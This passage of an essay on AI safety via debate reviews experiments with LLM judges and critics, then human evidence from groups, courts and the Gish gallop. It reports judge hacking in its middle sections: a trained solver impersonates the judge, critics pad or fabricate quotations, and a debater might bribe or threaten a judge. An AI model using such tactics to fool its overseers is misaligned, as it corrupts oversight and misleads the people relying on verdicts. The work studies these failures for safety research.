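Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary.

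The true side can find the decisive objection and still lose if the judge doesn't check it. In one case, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The critic pointed this out, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the code contained a special rule for zero and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The critic's skill probably explains most of the gains. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, but the score after debate barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. Debate brought both judges up to roughly the critic's level, so the better judge gained less. A simpler prompt also raised the smaller judge's score without a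 critic, which cut debate's gain in that pairing from 14 points to about seven.

These results don't measure the advantage of arguing for the truth between two equally skilled debaters, because the critic took whichever side it believed. The judge benefited from a second opinion that was better than its own, though sometimes wrong. Critics objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of all cases on the programming tasks, compared with less than 2% on the puzzles. On the programming tasks, they had often traced the code incorrectly. A false account of a program can convince a judge that isn't running it, whereas a made-up rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

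The answer key can be wrong too. In earlier experiments on another set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the supposedly wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faults in the tasks and found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge approved them, but this was scored as an error.

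### What rebuttals added

The researchers also tested the judge without the rebuttals, giving it only the solution and the critic's first response. In the three successful pairings, the verdict was the same as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time, and the difference in scores could be due to chance. With the Gemini models, the rebuttals changed one verdict out of 120. They had the most influence on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, which changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, mostly from rejecting the solution to approving it, without becoming more accurate.

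These results partly favor the true side. The experiments on lone persuaders left open how well someone can explain away a correct objection to a false claim. Here, proposers with wrong solutions could answer their critics, but overall they did not win the judges back after one good objection.

But the proposers defended solutions they had worked out themselves, and the critics said what they thought, so the wrong solutions were honest mistakes. If defending a wrong solution took more and more invention, as it did for Bob with the cat's green eye, the later speeches should have exposed more wrong solutions. Perhaps a single objection had already exposed most of the errors these critics could find. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that a false position gets harder to defend as the debate goes on.

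In the PSPACE argument, extra turns help because each one narrows the dispute. None of the debates in this section had rules that forced the debaters to narrow it, so they may have used extra turns only to repeat the first objection at greater length. Kenton and colleagues also found that changing the number of turns had little effect, and in the reading experiment people were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

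A direct test would assign one of two equally able models to defend an answer it knows to be wrong, make both debaters commit to specific sub-claims, and compare the true side's win rate after one, three and ten rounds. If lies are harder to sustain than to refute, the win rate should rise with the number of rounds. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals could be useful in training even if they don't change any verdicts.

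## Does the advantage last when debaters learn what wins over the judge?

Debaters in training would face the same judge, or the same kind of judge, many thousands of times. They would learn which points the judge can check and which mistakes the judge tends to make. Winning by exploiting those mistakes instead of by being right is called judge hacking. The PSPACE theorem does not account for judge hacking because it assumes a judge who is never wrong.

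### Random errors and regular errors

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict in one debate out of ten, at random. An argument that deserves to win still wins 90% of the time, so over many debates training will favour it. Asking the judge several times and averaging the verdicts speeds this up. Now suppose the judge always sides with whoever quotes a precise percentage. Averaging doesn't correct this bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time, and the debaters learn to quote more percentages because doing so wins.

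*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, relies on this difference. The argument is that random errors should average out during training, so only systematic ones are a concern, such as those caused by appeals to human biases or emotions. The paper lists how small the systematic error has to be as an open problem.

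The judge's error rate may have to be very small, because the debaters influence which claim the judge decides. In the disputed sum from earlier (14, 9, 23, 7, 31, 12, 5, 18), Alice truthfully says the total is 119, but suppose the judge regularly misreads a 7 as a 1. Bob, who is lying, disputes whichever half contains the 7. After three halvings, the judge looks up that entry, sees a 1 and rules against Alice. If the same judge had checked one entry at random, the chance of this mistake would have been only one in eight.

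More generally, suppose a judge predictably gets 5% of final claims wrong, and a debater can steer the debate to any of n unrelated claims. The chance that at least one of them is a claim the judge gets wrong is

1 − 0.95^n

| Claims the debater can steer to | Chance that the judge gets at least one wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

The debater also has to know which claims the judge gets wrong, and training on the judge's verdicts is a good way to find out. Choosing the final claim by public lottery would bring Bob's chance back down to 5%, but a dishonest Alice could still build her whole argument from the kind of claims the judge gets wrong.

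Kovařík and Carey compare finding such a weakness to finding a bug in a program. They add that a debater might bribe or threaten the judge, which works if the judge believes the debater could carry out the promise or threat, even if it couldn't.

### Judges with different weaknesses

Voudouris, Witte and Akata call for solutions to this problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris et al. show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

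A panel of judges is harder to exploit when its members make different mistakes. Suppose a judge gets 5% of claims wrong and a debater can steer the debate to any of 50 claims. The debater then has a 92% chance of finding at least one that the judge gets wrong. If three such judges have unrelated weaknesses and decide by majority, the majority is wrong about only 0.7% of claims, and the debater's chance falls to 30%. With seven such judges it falls to about 1%, but it would stay at 92% if all seven were copies of one judge, because they would all make the same mistakes.

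Real panels probably fall in between. When Carro and colleagues replaced three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with seven, majority-vote accuracy rose from 54% to 56%, which could be chance. They also had panels of seven discuss the debate before answering. Panels that mixed several models and personas improved from 58% to 64% during the discussion, while panels of identical judges fell from 51% to 48%. But these debaters had not trained against the judges, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mixed panel is harder to hack.

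### Rhetoric in detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far rhetoric can move human judges. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The debaters could interpret the facts as they liked but couldn't invent any, and the judges never saw the story.

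The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to include a rhetorical device and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The devices were extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, and anchoring, which meant building later speeches around the facts stated at the start.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, a device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The evidence for any single device is weak, since only about 75 people judged a debate with each one. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, and none was statistically significant.

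The researchers' selection of debates probably made the effect larger. Six AI models first judged every rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if the device had moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and none away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the devices' effect in an average debate. They may be a better guide to the effect of training, which also selects for what works.

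Assuming the true and false sides used devices equally often, one can also calculate from the published totals how often the judges were right.

| Who used a device | Judges who chose the culprit |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 51% |
| The side accusing the culprit | about 60% |
| The side accusing the innocent suspect | about 43% |

The true side won only 51% of the plain debates, so the devices had hardly any truth advantage to overcome. The experiment therefore shows only that rhetoric can decide a debate when the evidence doesn't, not that it can beat good evidence.

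Another oddity is that the first speaker won 71% of the plain debates, compared with 67% when the first speaker used a device and 50% when the second speaker did. So the first speaker gained nothing from a device, and the whole effect seems to come from the second speaker using one. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this may be noise.

Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order, with judges right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had the same speaking order in all its versions. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier.

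Noticing a device didn't make people better judges. Of those who saw one, about 30% correctly said which side had used it. They chose that side less often than other judges did (48% versus 63%), but were right about the culprit about as often (52% versus 51%). Judges who mark down a side for its style are as likely to mark down the true side as the false one. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

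In one story, a thief steals a necklace from a bedroom and leaves heel marks in the carpet. An innocent colonel is wearing a baggy suit with large pockets. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, and the rest 4 times out of 16. One judge found the pockets more persuasive than the heel marks after reading a debate in which the colonel's accuser had argued at extra length. But in the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, so relying on it doesn't always help.

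### When both sides can use the same device

Suppose the true side wins 55% of plain debates and a device multiplies the odds of winning by 1.44, the estimate from the detective study.

| | True side argues plainly | True side uses the device |
|---|---|---|
| False side argues plainly | 55% | 64% |
| False side uses the device | 46% | 55% |

The true side still wins 55% of debates if both sides use the device, because the effects cancel out, but it loses more often than it wins if only the false side uses it. Training a model against copies of itself should help prevent that imbalance, because both copies learn the same devices.

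Devices won't always cancel out. If both debaters give long speeches full of jargon and the judge can't follow the evidence, the true side's share will fall towards 50%, even though neither debater uses jargon better than the other. Devices may also fail to cancel out when the debaters have different roles. In most recent training experiments, one debater proposes a solution and the other criticises it, so a device that suits criticism may have no equivalent for the proposer.

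### Training against a fixed judge

In an early study of training debaters, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) had models argue for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win, but training lone consultants to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

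In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The same model plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not itself trained, then judges whether her final answer is correct. It gives eight verdicts on each debate, and Alice's reward is the share in her favour. Averaging the verdicts evens out random errors but not systematic ones.

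For comparison, the team trained Alice without Bob, and also trained her on the known answers. The debate runs used those answers only to measure accuracy, not as a reward.

| Source of Alice's reward | Her best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on known answers. The gap was less than five points, so the gain was only about two.

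The results after the peak matter more. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was getting better at fooling the judge. The correlation between the verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, declined steadily without Bob. With him, it held up much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping there is more useful than the two points suggest.

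When Alice trained alone, she learned to write comments in her solutions as if she were the judge. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also began declaring problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, she stopped impersonating the judge, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

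When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice became noticeably worse at solving new problems but only slightly worse at pleasing the judge on them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. Learning a trick therefore takes less training than learning to find the right answer, because the same trick works on many questions.

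Another of their experiments is more encouraging for the true side. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training on the judge's verdicts gradually overrode the instruction, apparently because it was easier to win with right answers. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as it did without the instruction. The same happened without Bob, so the judge must have been able to reject many wrong answers unaided.

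### The critic learns to hack the judge

These results depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques became much longer, and because the judge favoured longer text, he won on almost every problem, including problems Alice had solved correctly.

If Alice loses no matter what she answers, she can't learn from her reward to prefer right answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a summary of the work under the same title, that her accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, judge hacking is probably the normal outcome of debate training. But a word limit that prevents padding may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

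Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute Bob's advantage to going second. He can fit his attack to Alice's solution, while she must write one that survives any attack he might choose. They don't require Bob to be honest, because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's solutions. They model him on a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client, guilty or not.

The trained Bob was less impressive. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of his instructions was to confirm correct solutions, and another was to attack. By the end of training he behaved the same way under both, because training rewarded only attacks.

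*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour with other models and easier mathematics. The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, the critic would first agree that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge, a small Llama model, increasingly rejected correct solutions.

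Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the small judge, it ended up between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on known answers. Training can still reward the proposer for being right when the judge's individual verdicts are poor. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most right solutions lose, but a right solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the proposer does best by being right.

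The results come from a single training run per protocol, and Wells and colleagues say they put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone proposer's. They suggest penalising the critic for objections that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these fixes would last or whether the critic would find subtler tricks.

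### Does the critic need to keep learning?

In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of having a critic from the effect of improving the critic. For each of 28 questions, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then used a weaker judge's scores to select the most successful ones. This imitates training, which also makes whatever wins more common, without training any models.

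On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge liked best made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but made things worse on formal proofs. Picking the most successful critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training Alice alone, and sometimes did worse. The most likely reason for the difference is how much pressure the proposer was under. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions may not be enough to expose a fixed critic's blind spots, while a long training run can expose them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its proposers may not have faced enough pressure for a better critic to matter. Its debaters also couldn't reason privately, so a critic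 sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had stopped trusting it.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* returns to the 2018 experiment with hidden pictures but varies how hard the debaters search for a winning move. With a fixed judge, accuracy with a lone consultant fell as the consultant's search improved, while accuracy under debate stayed flat. But debate barely beat a simpler method that averaged the same judge's outputs over many random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed mainly to protect the judge from exploitation, and there was little sign that the debaters narrowed their disputes, which the PSPACE argument relies on. When the judges trained too, debate was only about as good as consultancy. Updating the judge may therefore provide some of the same protection as an opponent.

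### A wider gap between debater and judge

As AI systems improve, the people or models judging them will fall further behind. Kenton and colleagues simulated this gap by stopping their judge from reasoning privately and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. When Alice trained alone, she hacked this weakened judge faster. Bob also became bolder. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him.

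When Alice could reply to Bob, her accuracy recovered to nearly what it had been with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply had not helped. Replies help more when the critic has learned to bluff, which may be why rebuttals added so little in the experiments with untrained debaters, where the critics were mostly sincere.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well oversight works as a system becomes stronger than its overseer. They modelled oversight as a contest between the two, with chess-style ratings for both, and fitted the model to four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would normally win 91% of the time, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time with debate and between 9% and 14% with the other games. These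 estimates allow for a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger system. Debate did much better than the other games, but at this gap it would still fail too often to rely on. Success fell further when the system was stronger still.

Some judges may be too weak to benefit from a debate at all. For example, the judges in experiments by Elasky and colleagues often failed to check the critic's claims.

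### Which side gains more from skill

A debater can improve by learning more about the question or more about the judge. Learning about the question should mostly help the true side. In the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, for example, the true side's lead grew with the debaters' skill, probably because the text contained better quotations for that side.

Learning about the judge helps either debater, but the one arguing for the false position needs it more. It may also be easier than learning the truth. But in one experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the answer key while Alice's solutions stayed fixed. He became reasonably good at telling right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded only that, but improved slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Learning the truth was apparently easier for him than convincing the judge, which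 may have been too erratic or too hard to sway for him to learn from.

So greater skill favours the true side if the judge can easily check the point that decides the question and the rules don't give one side more room for tricks. The second condition is easy to violate, as the long critiques showed. Where both conditions roughly held in the mathematics experiment, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts stayed about the same while the debaters grew stronger. Training preserved the true side's advantage there, whereas it increased that advantage in the reading experiment.

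## What do discussion groups, courts and public debates show?

According to the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis (1986), whether the right answer wins an argument depends on whether it is demonstrable. For an answer to be demonstrable, the people who are wrong must know enough to recognise it as correct when they hear it, and the person who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. A finished sudoku is demonstrable because someone who couldn't have solved it can still check it.

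In research on small groups that have to agree on an answer, nobody has to defend an answer they know to be wrong, and every member is both debater and judge. Such studies can therefore show whether a correct argument persuades sincere opponents, but not whether it beats a skilled liar in front of a neutral judge.

### Groups in which somebody has the answer

A common test is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could break it.

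Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 70% to 80% of people solved this task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Later studies found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and from 20% to 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

We can't tell from these rates how often the person with the right answer won the argument. If 15% of people can solve the task alone, 56% of random groups of five will include a solver, so only 56% of groups would succeed even if solvers always won. Moshman and Geil's groups seem to have done better than that, which suggests that some of them worked out an answer that no member had at the start.

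Looking only at groups that began with a solver is more informative. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, did this with 98 students in Switzerland. In their problem, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. The students had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that one can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

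When working alone, 22% of the students got this problem right, compared with 63% after discussion. Eleven of the 22 groups in the analysis had at least one member who had solved it alone, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single solver had to persuade group members who all agreed on a different answer. The researchers left out a twelfth group with a solver, which gave a different answer because it argued that a widower may be neither married nor unmarried.

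### Arguments or confidence

Solvers may win because they sound sure of themselves. Trouche and colleagues tested this by presenting arguments in print, without a speaker. They gave 42 students in Paris three trick problems, then showed them one argument that an earlier participant had given for some answer. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of 35 cases after reading an argument for a wrong one.

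The Paul and Linda problem produced the same pattern online. An argument for the right answer persuaded 65 of 166 people who had given the usual wrong one, and an argument for the wrong answer persuaded none of the 19 who had been right. People who were more confident in their wrong answer were no less likely to give it up. To check that they hadn't picked unusually good arguments, the researchers repeated the experiment with arguments drawn at random. Arguments for the right answer persuaded 41 of 83 people, and arguments for the wrong answer persuaded none of 20.

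They also changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, and the answer to that does depend on whether Linda is married. The argument that had worked so well before now misled only one of 26 people. So readers were responding to its logic and not just its wording.

This truth advantage is far larger than the one that lone persuaders had with physics questions or conspiracy theories. The use of trick problems probably explains much of the difference. Anyone who solves one has usually considered and rejected the tempting wrong answer, so they learn nothing new from an argument for it. The arguments were also only a sentence or two long and came from ordinary participants. A persuader who could invent facts and answer objections might have argued for the false answer more successfully.

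### When a correct proof fails to persuade

Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French schoolchildren aged about 11, who worked alone and then in groups of four or five.

| Problem | Right answer | Tempting answer | Groups with a solver | Groups where the solver won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three birds circle a mountain in 30 minutes. How long do four birds take? | 30 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
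| A book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. How many books are there? | 76 | 77 | 9 | 8 |
| A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. What is the profit? | €20 | €10 | 13 | 8 |

The stamp problem is no harder to calculate than the other two, and more children solved it alone than either of them. But there is an appealing argument for the wrong answer: the collector gains €10, loses it by paying €80 for a stamp he had sold for €70, then gains €10 again. The mistake is to count the purchase as a loss, when the collector has the stamp in return. The solvers had added and subtracted correctly, but Trouche and colleagues suspect that they couldn't say what was wrong with the argument. In an earlier study, changing the problem to involve two different objects cut the share of undergraduates who gave the tempting wrong answer from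 46% to 12%.

A debater on the true side may therefore need both to prove the right answer and to explain why the wrong one looks right. Without that explanation, the children apparently relied on confidence. When the solvers were less confident on average than the rest of the group, the group got the stamp problem right in one case out of four, compared with nine out of ten for the other two problems.

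Confidence can also determine which answer adults choose. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, seven out of 12 still did. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few researchers have watched groups closely enough to know how often the person who is right demonstrates the solution. They found that the only group member with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't sure of it. A formal debate at least prevents that by assigning someone to argue for each answer.

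### Why the effect fades on questions of judgement

Whether an answer is demonstrable depends on the audience as well as the question. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave children a physics problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation. A physicist could have quickly demonstrated the right answer to another physicist, but discussion made the children's answers worse. Trouche and colleagues point out that 13-year-olds presumably didn't know the distinction, so the children with the wrong answer may well have had the more sensible arguments.

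Nobody can demonstrate the answer to a question of judgement, such as whether a company will still exist in ten years. Each side can offer decent reasons, but neither has an argument that the other would have to contradict itself to reject. Listeners then rely mainly on how many people agree and how sure they seem. For questions of perception and general knowledge, weighting members' individual answers by their confidence gives largely the same result as having them discuss the question. An expert with tacit knowledge also can't demonstrate her answer, even when there is a definite one, because she can't explain how she knows it.

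Some questions fall in between. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked people to work out a hidden rule from examples. Groups of four were as good as the best of four separate individuals at rejecting rules that didn't fit the evidence, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct rule. This makes sense if it is easier to show that a rule is wrong than that it is right. Suppose the examples so far are 2, 4 and 8. If the next one is 10, everybody can see that the rule isn't "double the last number". But if it is 16, the rule might be doubling or might be "increasing even numbers", and someone who has guessed correctly can't prove it.

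That is mildly encouraging for debates between two answers when one of them must be right, because the judge only needs to see the false one refuted. If both answers might be wrong, refuting one doesn't show that the other is right.

The people in all these groups wanted the right answer, whereas debaters may not. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned just as much. But the researchers attribute this learning to pooled information and feedback on payoffs. People who lose money on a wrong answer learn that it was wrong, while a judge who needs a debate usually gets no such feedback.

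### Two lawyers or one investigator

A jury is also a discussion group, usually one that must settle a question of judgement. According to *Jury Research in America*, the side with the majority on the first ballot wins in about 90% of cases. The majority may often be right, but a lone juror evidently can't count on the success that lone solvers had with the Paul and Linda problem.

Courts also provide a comparison between debate and its main alternative. In the adversarial procedure of English-speaking countries, each party's lawyer finds and presents evidence for that side. In the inquisitorial procedure of continental Europe, the judge does most of the investigating.

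The economist Gordon Tullock thought the adversarial procedure was obviously worse. *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* (Zywicki, 2007) sets out his argument. Suppose each party pays for 45% of the effort in a trial and the state pays for 10%. One of the parties is in the wrong, so 45% of the effort goes into misleading the court. If the state paid for 90% and each party for 5%, only 5% of the effort would go into misleading the court.

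Tullock admitted that he had no real data on which courts make fewer mistakes. His argument also assumes that a dollar spent on misleading the court does as much as a dollar spent on informing it, which amounts to assuming that truth has no advantage. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, the true side should win a contest of 45% against 45%. Economic theory doesn't settle the question, because different models favour different procedures depending on their assumptions. In a recent model, presented in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi find that even cross-examination makes decisions worse without suitable safeguards.

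Laboratory experiments can test this question better than real trials because the researchers know the facts and decide who argues for which side. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) controlled the share of discovered evidence that favoured each party. According to Zywicki's summary, lawyers with a weak case worked harder than neutral investigators, but the adversarial procedure didn't otherwise systematically turn up more information, except where facts were hard to discover.

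Extra work by the weaker side can make a court's decision more or less accurate. It helps if it uncovers a decisive fact that a neutral investigator would have stopped too early to find. But suppose that 30 facts favour the plaintiff and 10 favour the defendant, all equally important. A neutral investigator who finds 12 facts at random will report about nine for the plaintiff and three for the defendant. If the defendant's lawyer keeps looking until he also has nine, the court will see equal evidence on both sides, even though no one has said anything false.

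Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) studied cases with a hidden fact and found that the inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing it when only one party knew. The adversarial procedure was better when the other party had some clue, which the researchers called correlated information. An opponent has every reason to expose a hidden fact, but without a clue can only guess what to ask. In a debate between two copies of the same AI model, the opponent would normally have such a clue, as long as both copies have seen the same material.

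Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that when the hidden fact was not revealed, people didn't draw conclusions from silence the way the arbitrator does in Shin's model. Those in the adversarial procedure were more likely to split the money equally. In the earlier example of 35 disputes without proof, an equal split would give half the money to each of the 30 plaintiffs who deserved none.

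Researchers can give both sides similar means in these experiments, but real litigants' means often differ enormously. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, argue that under adversarial rules, personal wealth is the main limit on how much a party can investigate, which could produce large inequalities. A poor defendant's conviction may therefore reflect a cheap defence and be weak evidence of how well the true position fares when both sides have equal means.

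### What judges think of juries' verdicts

Real verdicts can seldom be checked against the truth. DNA tests have exposed some wrongful convictions, but only in unusual cases where there was something to test. Researchers have instead asked judges how they would have decided the cases that juries heard. Kalven and Zeisel asked about more than 3,500 American criminal trials in the 1950s, and the National Center for State Courts repeated the exercise for 290 trials in 2000 and 2001. The figures below leave out trials in which the jury couldn't agree.

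| Outcome | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both for conviction | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both for acquittal | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Jury acquitted, judge would have convicted | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Jury convicted, judge would have acquitted | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries therefore agreed 80% of the time in the first study and 77% in the second. Spencer points out in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006) that this is less impressive than it sounds, because they would have agreed 62% of the time by chance if each had kept its overall conviction rate but ignored the facts of the case.

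Agreement can still give a rough idea of accuracy. If judge and jury are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 77% then gives a p of about 87%. Spencer thinks this is probably too high, because the judge and jury watch the same trial. A witness who lies convincingly is likely to fool both, and their shared mistake counts as agreement.

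With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that the juries in the newer study convicted 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones, so the prosecution won 86% of the time when it was right and 25% when it was wrong. These figures are the closest thing to a win rate for the true side in court. The estimates also imply that roughly 73% of the defendants were guilty and that juries were right about 83% of the time, so convicting every defendant without a trial would have been only ten points less accurate. The estimates are uncertain, and the trials came from four places that the researchers didn't choose at random.

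Even a perfect estimate of this kind wouldn't isolate the effect of argument, because a guilty person often leaves fingerprints, witnesses and a motive, and the police have usually looked for these before a lawyer says anything. Some disagreements between judges and juries may also not be about the facts. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found that judges convicted more than juries when the evidence was of medium strength, which may simply mean that juries demand more proof. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, cite Kalven and Zeisel's suggestion that jurors feel free to act on values outside the law when the evidence is close.

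Trials are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Economists such as Priest and Klein have argued that parties tend to settle when both can predict the verdict. Suppose that 80 out of 100 disputes are clear and are settled in favour of whoever is right. The other 20 go to trial, and the side that is right wins 11. That side wins only 55% of trials but prevails in 91 of the 100 disputes, many of them because the other side expected to lose the argument.

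### The Gish gallop

A Gish gallop is a debating technique in which a speaker makes so many claims, so fast, that the opponent can't answer them all in the time available. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named it in 1994 after Duane Gish, an American creationist who often argued against evolution in public debates. Few of the claims need to be good. Saying that there are no transitional fossils takes three seconds, but a biologist who wants to refute this has to explain what such a fossil would look like, then describe one or two.

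Suppose two debaters get equal time. One has 120 bad claims and needs ten seconds to state each, while the other needs a minute to refute each one.

| Minutes for each side | Claims made | Claims refuted | Claims left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

A longer debate lets the biologist catch up only because the galloper runs out of claims. If the galloper could keep inventing them, five sixths would go unanswered however long the debate lasted.

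This seems to contradict the photograph game, where lying was harder, but in that game Alice kept asking about the same green spot. Most of the effort in lying goes into defending the lie afterward. If time runs out before the questions come, or if the liar can move on to another claim, the liar avoids that effort, and lying becomes easier than refuting.

Gish's debates show that this can happen in front of a real audience, but they are poor evidence of how often the true position wins when debaters are equally matched. He probably had much more practice at debating than most of the scientists he faced, and his audiences may have already made up their minds. A scientist who failed to persuade the audience may have been right but badly prepared and short of time.

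The journalist Mehdi Hasan advises anyone facing a Gish gallop to pick the most ridiculous claim, refute it and refuse to move on. This resembles Christiano's rule that whoever loses the argument over a disputed sub-claim loses the debate. Hasan's tactic works well against a speaker whose case depends on that claim, but a galloper can reply that the other claims remain unanswered.

The same tactic works against honest people. If the true figure is 43 and a scientist says 40, an opponent can spend the rest of the debate attacking her carelessness. People defending the right answer often make such mistakes, as the human advisers did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A judge who punished every slip would therefore often rule against the side that is right.

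A better rule would require each side to name at the start the few claims its conclusion depends on, and the judge to ignore everything else. If a galloper has to choose three claims, the biologist can answer them in three minutes and has 17 minutes left for follow-up questions.
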